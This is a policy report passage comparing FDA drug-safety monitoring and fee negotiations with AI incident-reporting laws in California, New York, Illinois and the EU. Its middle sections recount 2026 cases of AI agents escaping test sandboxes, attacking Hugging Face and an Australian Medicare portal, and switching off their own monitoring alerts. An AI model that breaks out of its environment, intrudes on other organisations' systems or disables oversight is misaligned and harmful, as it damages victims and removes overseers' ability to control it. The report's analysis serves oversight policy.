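Several partners have commercial ties to the companies whose drugs Sentinel studies. Carelon Research, part of the insurer Elevance Health, and Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, both supply data to Sentinel and do research for drug companies. Drug companies can also query part of the Sentinel network, much as the FDA does, through a program called IMEDS. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress set up to support the FDA, runs the program.

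Partners can decline a query, and one that earns money from a drug's maker might prefer not to help show that the drug is dangerous. Declining is less risky than tampering with a result, because a partner can have ordinary reasons to decline, such as having too few patients on the drug, while an altered result would probably stand out beside those of other partners. The FDA could address this fairly easily by publishing which partners it asked and which ones answered. Commercial ties may also do some good, because a partner that sells research has a reason to keep its data clean.

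Apart from IMEDS, the access report describes less access for sponsors and the public than its title suggests. It lists programs and results that Sentinel already publishes and ways to contact the Operations Center. The Innovation Center also ran pilot projects that let outside investigators work directly with data in a secure copy of the system, but their purpose was to develop methods. The report also counts a newsletter as outreach, noting that 1,278 people in industry and 428 in universities opened the July 2024 issue.

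At a meeting in January 2026, consumer groups also asked for public access to Sentinel data so that independent researchers could verify Sentinel's findings. The FDA replied that its agreements with partners allow only the agency to access the data, though researchers can obtain much of the Medicare and Medicaid data through a federal service. Outsiders can therefore check a study that used Medicare records, as other researchers did with Graham's comparison of dabigatran and warfarin, but not one that used data from commercial insurers.

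### What industry asked for

On November 5, 2025, FDA officials and industry representatives began negotiating the safety part of PDUFA VIII, which would cover fiscal years 2028 to 2032. The industry team included staff from Johnson & Johnson, Amgen and two trade associations, PhRMA and BIO. Johnson & Johnson makes ustekinumab, one of the drugs whose risks the FDA has studied through ARIA instead of ordering the company to study them.

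The FDA first asked for enough money to maintain Sentinel but not to expand it. In December it said it did not need more money for the pregnancy and negative control projects, which it expected to finish. It also proposed using some of the money for running costs to hire ten people to do analyses in place of contractors.

Industry wanted ARIA to replace more of the studies that the FDA orders from companies when it approves a drug. On December 10 the FDA presented its reasons for finding ARIA insufficient, and industry asked for more openness about sufficiency determinations, wider access for sponsors to Sentinel's data and analyses, and quarterly meetings. On December 17 the FDA said that parts of this were not feasible, but did not specify which in its minutes. Wider access was probably one of them, since the partners control their own data.

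Companies often submit a plan for a study the FDA has ordered and then learn that the agency will not accept it. The FDA's center for biologics already reviews short outlines of such studies before approval, and industry wanted the drug center to do the same. By January 21, the FDA and industry both saw value in letting companies submit these outlines voluntarily.

The FDA described the resulting deal to consumer groups in April, confirmed in May that negotiations were over, and released the proposed commitment letter in August. The table compares the requests with the deal as the FDA described it in April and as two law firms described it in August, in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) and Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

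| Request | Who asked | Proposed agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain Sentinel's funding | FDA | Continued investment in data, processes, tools and reviewer training |
| Ten FDA staff to run analyses | FDA | Sentinel is a hiring priority |
| More openness about sufficiency determinations | Industry | No specific commitment described |
| Wider sponsor access to data | Industry | No commitment described |
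| Quarterly meetings | Industry | Technical meetings twice a year |
| More ARIA studies in place of ordered ones | Industry | No target described |
| Early review of plans for ordered studies | Industry | FDA will explore a process for this |

Industry got half the meetings it wanted and a possible way to discuss its own studies earlier. According to the FDA's April account, the agency will also simplify the annual reporting on Sentinel. The latest figures on how often ARIA was sufficient come from the 2025 assessment, which was done because PDUFA VII required it. If simpler reports leave out those figures and the reasons behind them, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether Sentinel is replacing company studies.

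### Does paying give companies leverage?

The companies whose drugs Sentinel monitors have some influence over which methods it develops. The FDA says the negative control projects came out of industry requests for methods that would help show whether drugs work as well as whether they are safe. A company could use such methods to support an application for a new use of its drug. The FDA also benefits, since negative controls might have exposed the hidden differences between patients that probably distorted its montelukast study.

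Companies also have better access to the people who run the system. At the April meeting, several participants objected that independent researchers could not attend the new technical meetings between the FDA and industry. They said the meetings open to them gave little chance to raise substantive questions, for example about drugs taken during pregnancy. The FDA consults consumer groups during the negotiations, but they do not negotiate the letter. In January, some of these groups said that Sentinel had produced few actionable results and asked whether it was cost-effective compared with other ways of monitoring drugs.

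Pressure on the FDA to find ARIA sufficient would be the most worrying kind. Industry's request for more such findings is partly support for independent research, but each finding also spares a company from paying for a study. If the FDA called ARIA sufficient for a question that claims data cannot answer, a reassuring study could replace an ordered one that would have found harm. For saxagliptin, the company's trial found an increase in heart failure that Sentinel's study did not. Fortunately, the agreement as described sets no target for sufficiency findings.

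Fees give companies much less control than paying for a particular study would. Companies paid 2,781 annual program fees in fiscal year 2025, so the maker of any one drug provides a tiny part of the total, and it can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a Sentinel result. Industry negotiates as a group and only once every five years.

The FDA's behavior also counts against the suspicion that fees buy favorable findings. While collecting them, it used Sentinel to add a skin cancer warning to hydrochlorothiazide and to argue against the application for sotagliflozin. The minutes record no request from industry to choose Sentinel's questions or change a result, but the FDA writes and publishes the minutes, so such a request would be unlikely to appear in them.

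Stable funding also matters because a study of lymphoma takes years, and nobody can plan one with money that might run out within months. American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* (2026) describes PDUFA's traditional bargain as stable funding in exchange for predictable performance. For more than a decade, this funding has let Sentinel study questions that the FDA chose, which probably justifies the influence that industry gained over methods and meetings.

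Sentinel's funding has been stable but has not grown. The FDA's opening proposal did not ask industry for money to add the detailed clinical data that ARIA lacks, so industry did not turn down such a request. The new agreement would also lower the starting base for fees across the whole drug review program by $48.3 million, mainly because of administrative savings, according to Akin. If Congress wants ARIA to answer more than one in eight of the questions that would otherwise go to companies, it will probably have to provide the money.

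### Sentinel 3.0

The FDA plans to replace the current system with one that lets its own staff analyze the data directly. It began asking companies for ideas in May 2025, published an outline in September and changed the plan in March 2026. *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026), an FDA notice to potential contractors, describes separate contracts for data, a platform to hold the data and scientific support.

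| Task | Sentinel now | Sentinel 3.0 as planned in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining data | Operations Center works with each partner | One data broker licenses data from many sources |
| Holding data | Each partner | A central platform that the government owns and a contractor operates |
| Running analyses | Partners run the center's programs | FDA staff, with contractors for complex studies |

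The broker would buy insurance claims, claims linked to health records, prescription data and other records. It would remove patients' identities from the data and take legal responsibility for all of it. The platform already exists, so the FDA is not asking contractors to build one.

Direct access would make some studies much faster. In the arthritis example earlier in this report, an FDA scientist could have checked the same afternoon whether sicker patients were getting the new drug, without sending out a second program. The agency also hopes to add more test results and doctors' notes, which would address the most common reason the FDA finds ARIA insufficient.

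Easy access also makes selective reporting easier. Under the present system, each new analysis requires sending another program to the partners, which takes effort and leaves a record. An analyst working directly on the data can try twenty adjustments in a day and report one, which is the same problem that makes company studies hard to trust. The FDA could guard against this by registering its study plans in advance and keeping a public log of the analyses its staff ran.

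It's also unclear how much of the work FDA staff could take over. The agency asked for ten positions, while HigherGov estimates that the bridge contract supports about 113 full-time workers. That estimate is rough, and some of those people do work that the new platform would make unnecessary. But as of March, the FDA still planned to include complex studies in the third contract, and its *Draft Request for Proposal_Sentinel 3.0_Tiers 1-6* (2026) calls this "Studies-As-A-Service." The FDA will probably keep relying on contractors for its hardest questions.

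Using a data broker would affect Sentinel's independence more. Some of the insurers that volunteered for Sentinel may refuse to license their records for a central database, which would make it harder to cover the 100 million people that the law requires. The FDA would also depend on a single company for its data. Drug companies are usually among the best customers of firms that license health records, so the contract should forbid the broker to tell drug companies what the FDA is studying. The FDA told sponsors in November that their access would still depend on agreements about the data's use, though they may hope it becomes easier once the data are in one place.

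The FDA does not appear to have awarded any of the three contracts as of early October 2026. Companies had until March 23 to comment on the draft request for proposals, which was not an invitation to bid. The first period of the bridge contract ended on September 28, and the FDA can extend it by up to a year.

The fee agreement isn't final either. The FDA scheduled a public meeting on it for September 16 and is accepting comments until October 16. It must send its recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. BIO has promised to work with Congress to renew the program on time. If Congress does not renew it, the FDA's authority to collect these fees will expire on September 30, 2027, two days after the last possible day of the bridge contract.

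## AI incident reports: who must file, and who found the incidents of 2026

When the FDA suspects a drug is unsafe, it can look at adverse event reports, run a study through Sentinel or order one from the company. A government concerned about an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to rely mostly on the developer, the company that trained it. American developers do not need approval to release a new model, so no agency has trial data to reanalyze. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states have passed or begun to apply laws that copy the oldest of the FDA's sources by requiring companies to report harm.

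An AI incident report is an account of harm or a dangerous failure involving an AI system, filed with an authority or a public database. The new reporting rules had an early test in 2026, when AI systems from several developers got out of their test environments and into other organizations' computers.

### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it applies to "frontier developers," companies that have trained or started training a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, which only the largest models need. They must report any "critical safety incident," which the law defines as one of the following:

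- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an AI-assisted weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack.
- The developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
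- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

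Drug companies have the same 15 days but must report far more, because their duty does not depend on what caused the event. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over claims that include ChatGPT coaching people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those people had been taking a new drug, its maker would have had to report each suicide it heard of. OpenAI probably doesn't have to report any of them under SB 53, because the deaths happened one at a time and OpenAI had not lost control of the chatbot.

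Members of the public can also file reports through Cal OES's online portal. The office must review developers' reports, but it only "may" review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from public records requests. Officials can share them with legislators and the governor, though companies may have redacted what they regard as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027 the office will write a yearly summary of anonymized totals. Few companies train models this large, so protecting their identities may require leaving out most of what readers would want to know.

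Developers with revenue above $500 million also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries are confidential too.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois largely copied California's definition of an incident but shortened the reporting deadline. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do so.

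| | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives it | Publication | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | The four kinds of incident above | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Nearly the same | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports by that office | January 1, 2027 |
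| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Nearly the same | 72 hours, or 24 if life is in danger | State emergency agency and attorney general | Yearly report from 2029 | January 1, 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | No general duty to publish | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from 2026 |

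New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of its duties fall on large developers, but smaller ones that train frontier models must also report incidents, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Large developers will also share the cost of running part of the scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The charge resembles the FDA's user fees, except that the state does not negotiate it with the companies.

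In Illinois the 72 hours begin when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open. Illinois is also the first state to require outside audits of developers. An auditor with access to internal files might find incidents that a developer never reported, as FDA inspectors did at Novo Nordisk. The duties begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, expects the first public report a year later.

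The EU code gives a signatory two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It allows ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Latham & Watkins's *EU AI Act* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting partly open, which gives developers some room to decide what is serious.

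Google and OpenAI agreed to the code, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty (ITPro, *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta must still obey the act, but the code's fixed deadlines don't apply to it. The AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on sale (Society for Computers & Law, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025).

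The European Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that this will hold in practice. American rules give drug companies the same assurance. The assurance matters more for AI, because a drug company reporting a stroke usually does not know whether its drug was to blame, while a developer reporting a break-in by its own software is describing what its product did.

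### Databases built from the news

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, and anyone can contribute to it. Its editors collect published accounts, mostly news stories, and group those about the same event. The database has recorded more than a thousand incidents since 2020, including wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and scams that used cloned voices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software to scan the news for similar cases. In 2025 the OECD proposed a common format for incident reports with 29 items, seven of them mandatory, so that countries could compare their records.

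Both projects cover the everyday harms that SB 53 leaves out, and anyone can read their entries. But they depend on a journalist having heard about the incident, so publicity distorts them more than it distorts the FDA's database. A wave of news stories about one chatbot will add entries whether or not that chatbot is more dangerous than its rivals. Neither project can include a failure inside a developer's test laboratory unless the developer or a victim discloses it.

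### The attack on Hugging Face

On July 11, 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models began attacking Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and nobody had told the models to attack another company. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

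Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, and published an account on July 16. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and announced this the next day. The California Department of Justice's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes OpenAI's claim that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

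An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

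The law may not exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running, though KQED says it does. The exclusion applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, a court might decide that the law covered the attack, provided the state could also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer deciding by itself whether to report would probably conclude that the law didn't cover it.

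A shorter deadline would have made little difference. If the law had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report it, two weeks after it told the public. New York and Illinois have 72-hour deadlines but use nearly the same definition, so their laws would not have covered the attack either. The EU's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach comes closest to covering it, though it is unclear how that deadline applies to an internal test involving an unreleased model.

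### The cases that took months

OpenAI's agents had already entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on June 18. The Australian government learned of this on September 10, 84 days later. OpenAI probably found the case in its wider review of its agents' activity after the Hugging Face attack. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company had notified the affected organizations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

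The American laws would not have shortened those 84 days by much, because their deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that does not check what its agents did can legally report an incident months after it happened. Drug companies have less room for delay, because their 15 days begin when a patient or doctor contacts them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in July that its models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The misconfigured tests dated back to April, so the oldest case may have been more than three months old when Anthropic announced it. The company disclosed a fourth case in September.

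In July, KQED noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, but that Google DeepMind, Meta and others might also have had them. Google and Meta have since disclosed cases. By November, OpenAI was saying that every major laboratory had found the problem.

| Incident | Who first made it known | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 11–13 | Hugging Face, to the public | 3 days after the attack ended, and 7 until OpenAI found that its agents were responsible |
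| Australian Medicare portal, June 18 | Probably OpenAI | 84 days until the government knew |
| Three organizations, in tests dating back to April | Anthropic, to the public | Possibly more than 3 months |

### What outside investigators could see

On August 26, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Hugging Face had concluded from its own records that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which examined the agents' reasoning and messages, thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored. The difference could matter for preventing another attack, and it is hard to see from the victim's records alone. But OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, so METR could not have done this work without the company's cooperation.

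The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tasks in a simulated network, with the company's cybersecurity filters turned off. The model attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web (September 2026). The institute's staff designed the test and analyzed the results, so their evidence is more independent than a developer's reports about itself. But they needed OpenAI to supply the model, and a simulation cannot show how many real incidents have occurred.

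### More than 80 losses of control

State officials also tried to find out what had happened. A coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI for information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama announced a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on November 16.

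California's complaint contains the best evidence so far of how much goes unreported. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, about a third at most. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, such as an agent visiting a website it should not have and doing nothing there. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not given the state the details.

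The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and said it would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

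OpenAI's defense has some merit. No law clearly required it to publish any of the 27, and a developer that looks hard for incidents and admits them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither. If the first company to give a figure is also the first that a state sues, other companies may be slower to count their own incidents.

In early October OpenAI also disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Because the agents were in use rather than being tested, this may be closer to the deception that SB 53 covers. But the state keeps incident reports confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

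### How this compares with drug reports

Drug reporting also depends on manufacturers, which send nearly all the reports. But most of those reports begin with a patient or a doctor outside the company, who could have reported to the FDA directly. Of the 2026 incidents, the attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of an outsider noticing first, and Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff. The Medicare case suggests that a victim may not notice at all.

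| | Drug reports in the United States | AI incident reports in California |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually notices the harm | Patient or doctor | The developer, or sometimes the victim |
| What the company must report | Every serious event, whatever its cause | Four kinds of incident, most involving death, injury or catastrophe |
| When the deadline starts | When the company first hears of the event | When the developer discovers a qualifying incident |
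| How officials find missing reports | FDA inspectors read company files | Subpoenas, lawsuits and employees who come forward |
| Who can read the reports | Anyone, without patients' names | State officials |

Unlike FDA inspectors, California's lawyers had no right to walk in and read a company's files. They went to court after their subpoena produced little. Their office has also asked the public for information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

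Public access also matters. Moore and Ma used the FDA's database to check for late or incomplete reports, which nobody could do with California's anonymized totals.

### Proposals for better reporting

Researchers had proposed AI reporting systems modeled on drug safety reporting before the 2026 incidents. Gailmard, Spence and Ho argued in *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, a 2025 policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that testing before release cannot anticipate every harm, so governments need to learn from what happens in use. They thought a government could start with a small system and expand it without needing a large new agency.

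Reports from users would cover the everyday harms that SB 53 leaves out, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice. But users cannot report what happens inside a developer's test laboratory, so their reports would not have revealed most of the 2026 incidents. There could also be too many reports to handle. The FDA copes with the number it receives partly because it has a standard medical vocabulary and thousands of drugs to compare. "The chatbot misled me" is harder to classify than liver failure, and two users may be describing different versions of the same product.

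Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) borrows from software security. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for outside researchers. Developers would run disclosure programs and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected, because a flaw in one company's model often exists in others.

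The legal protection matters because probing a model for weaknesses may break its terms of use. Developers can object that real attackers would claim to be researchers, and that a shared collection of unfixed flaws would be valuable to criminals. Software companies have dealt with both problems for years, mainly by keeping reports private until a fix is ready. An AI model can be harder to fix because there may be no single line of code to correct, so reports could stay secret for a long time. The proposal also works best for models that outsiders can use, but several of the 2026 incidents involved unreleased ones.

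OpenAI wants California to amend SB 53 to address incidents during testing more directly. Developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. This is a change of position for OpenAI, which opposed Wiener's earlier AI safety bill in 2024. Requiring developers to look for incidents would address the weakness in the Medicare case, where a deadline that started at discovery did not help.

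The proposed wording is still narrow. In July OpenAI also disclosed that an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. That might not count as an incident, because no other organization's confidential information was at stake. The case in which agents switched off OpenAI's own monitoring would probably not count either. Developers would also do the monitoring themselves, so the state would still depend on them to look properly and report what they found.

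On September 4, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on developers to agree on a common pace of development and to have outside organizations verify that they keep to it (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). On November 18, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

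Employees and outside testers could also report what developers leave out. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers to the authorities, but it does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Organizations that test models for developers are among the few outsiders likely to see an incident inside a laboratory, but they need the developer's permission to keep working there.

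## Whether AI leaves records that outsiders hold

The FDA can study a drug through Sentinel without asking its maker because pharmacies and hospitals have already recorded who took the drug and who fell ill. An AI developer often holds the only full record of what its system did, so incident reporting depends heavily on developers. Governments would depend on them less if other organizations kept usable records of who uses AI systems and who is harmed. Cloud companies, hospitals and market researchers keep some of these records, but nobody appears to have combined them into anything like Sentinel.

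### What made insurance claims usable

Hospitals and pharmacies file claims to get paid, and leaving out a code can cost them the payment. The records are therefore fairly complete and follow one format, regardless of anyone's opinion of the drug. Sentinel also needed a way to link prescriptions to later hospital stays, other patients for comparison, a law, and a budget.

| What Sentinel needed | Drugs | AI |
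|---|---|---|
| An outsider who records use | Pharmacies and insurers | Sometimes, when another company runs the model |
| An outsider who records harm | Hospitals and insurers | For medical crises and break-ins, but rarely for bad advice |
| A link between use and harm in one person | Insurance member number | Almost never |
| Standard codes | For drugs and diagnoses | None for most harms, and product names that cover many models |
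| A comparison group | People on a similar drug | Users of another model, or people who use none |
| A law and a budget | 2007 law, fees and appropriations | In the EU, a right to request some data |

The most serious gap is that records of AI use are not linked to records of harm. A psychiatrist's notes and a chatbot's logs may cover the same night, but the hospital files its notes under a patient number and the developer files its logs under an e-mail address, so neither can look up the other's records.

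Codes are a smaller problem but would take years to fix. A pharmacy's code identifies a drug and its strength, while "ChatGPT" is the name of an app that has run many models. "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, so this harm has no standard code. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes ways to embed a pattern in a model's output so that investigators can trace it to the model. A bank could use such a pattern to identify which model wrote a fraudulent e-mail, but the techniques are not yet standardized.

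People who don't use AI could serve as a comparison group, though that group may be shrinking. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about a third of Americans had used generative AI outside work. OpenAI has since said that three in five American adults used AI tools for their health within three months, according to TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* The two questions were different, so the figures don't measure growth, but people who never use AI are becoming less typical. They are already older and poorer than users, so it would be fairer to compare users of two chatbots, much as Graham compared Vioxx with celecoxib.

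### Why usage counts matter

Even without linked records, a regulator that receives reports of harm needs to know how many people use each model. Suppose it has these figures for two invented chatbots:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious harm | 40 | 10 |
| Users | 400 million | 50 million |
| Reports per million users | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Model A has four times as many reports and would get most of the attention, but Model B has twice the rate. That difference is only a reason to look further. With so few reports, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from about 1 to 4, so chance could almost explain the difference. The difference would also disappear if Model B's users spent twice as long with it or were twice as likely to report a problem.

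*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists the number of users among the first things governments should request from AI companies. It notes that this figure is coarse and that a survey might serve just as well.

Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act already requires search engines to publish their EU user numbers at least every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) gives OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's search function as about 159 million people a month, averaged over the six months to March 2026.

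OpenAI calculated that number only to comply with the act, and describes it as approximate (Search Engine Journal). The number leaves out people who use ChatGPT without searching the web. If a regulator divided reports from all European users by 159 million, and twice that many people used ChatGPT, the resulting rate would be double the true one.

### What developers count themselves

Developers voluntarily publish much more detailed statistics. OpenAI has said about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users ask a health question each week. TechTarget cautions that readers can consider OpenAI's report product marketing, and notes that it does not discuss whether ChatGPT's answers were accurate.

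In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that about 0.15% of users expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT each week. ChatGPT had a reported 700 million weekly users that year, so this would be about a million people. The figure is useful, and no outsider could have produced it. But it cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone more suicidal, because many people have such thoughts without using a chatbot and OpenAI doesn't normally learn who later went to a hospital.

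Blank and colleagues also point out that research by OpenAI and Anthropic contains a great deal about what people do inside a chatbot but little about the rest of their lives. Each company also records the events, chooses the question, does the analysis and pays for it, so its statistics are not independent by any of the standards that apply to a drug study.

### Companies that run other companies' models

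OpenAI develops ChatGPT's models and runs them itself, though it may rent the servers. Other models reach users through a separate host, such as Microsoft, which hosts a model by the French developer Mistral. A host bills its customers, so it has a commercial reason to record their use accurately, as an insurer does.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies use their billing records and logs to calculate how much computing each customer has done:

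Computing = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed used × seconds in use × number of chips

A customer using 1,000 chips for 30 days, each at half its peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, would do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a little over 1% of the amount that brings a developer under California's law. The host would report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. Hosts would also need to share information with each other, since a customer could divide its work among several of them. From these records, the authorities might learn that someone was training a large model they didn't know about, but not whether the model had harmed anyone.

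Records from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of models, show more about use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzed its logs of more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each entry gave the model, time and length of the exchange, but the researchers never saw the text. Software sorted about 0.25% of the exchanges into topics such as programming and role-play, all from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount.

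Most of the paper's authors worked for OpenRouter and the rest for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the study is independent of most model developers but not of the company that holds the data. OpenRouter says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and economists at MIT and Boston University have also used its records. The records don't include outcomes, and OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical of people who use chatbots on their phones.

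Privacy is the main obstacle to extending records from how customers train models to how they run them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), governments could in principle ask hosts to keep records of both, but monitoring individual requests intrudes on users far more than monitoring a training run, and the legal basis for it is underdeveloped. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that customers who rent hardware to run their own models would be even harder to monitor without new privacy technology. Anyone who runs a freely available model on a private computer leaves no record with a host.

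### Businesses that use AI on their customers

A hospital that uses software to read scans can know which patients' scans the software read and what happened to those patients. An employer that uses AI to screen job applications has a file on every applicant and knows whom it rejected. These records are the closest AI equivalents of insurance claims, because an organization other than the developer has data on both the use and the outcome for the same person.

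However, each organization holds only its own data, which *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns may limit monitoring after release. One hospital might see two missed tumors and attribute them to chance, while fifty such hospitals together would see a hundred. Sentinel solved this problem by sending the same program to every partner, and this method would work for AI if hospitals recorded which version of the software they used.

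*The Regulation of Uncertainty* (2025), from CHAI, a coalition of health systems and technology companies, says that hospitals and clinics have direct access to the relevant data but need incentives to take part and a process that avoids excessive work. Employers have even less reason to volunteer, since the results could be used against them as evidence of discrimination.

The FDA regulates AI medical devices, but the reports it receives on them have the same weaknesses as its drug reports. *General Framework Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices* (Glenn Cohen, 2025) examined the agency's database of device problems for about 950 AI products from 2010 to 2023 and found it insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. Running the same programs on patient records across a hospital network would address this more directly than asking for better reports.

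### App stores and browser panels

An app store records which account installed a chatbot and when, but not what the person did with it. Downloads are also a poor count of users, because someone may install an app on two phones or never open it.

Browser panels record much more. Comscore, which measures website audiences, offers households free software and other rewards for letting it track browsing on their home computers. Blank and colleagues used its records on more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024, so they could compare households' behavior before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

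People who take up a chatbot may change their habits for other reasons, such as losing a job. The researchers therefore used each household's browsing in 2021 to measure how useful a chatbot was likely to be to it, and relied only on the differences in ChatGPT use that this measure predicted. They estimated that ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about four and a half (150 log points) and did not change the time spent on productive online tasks.

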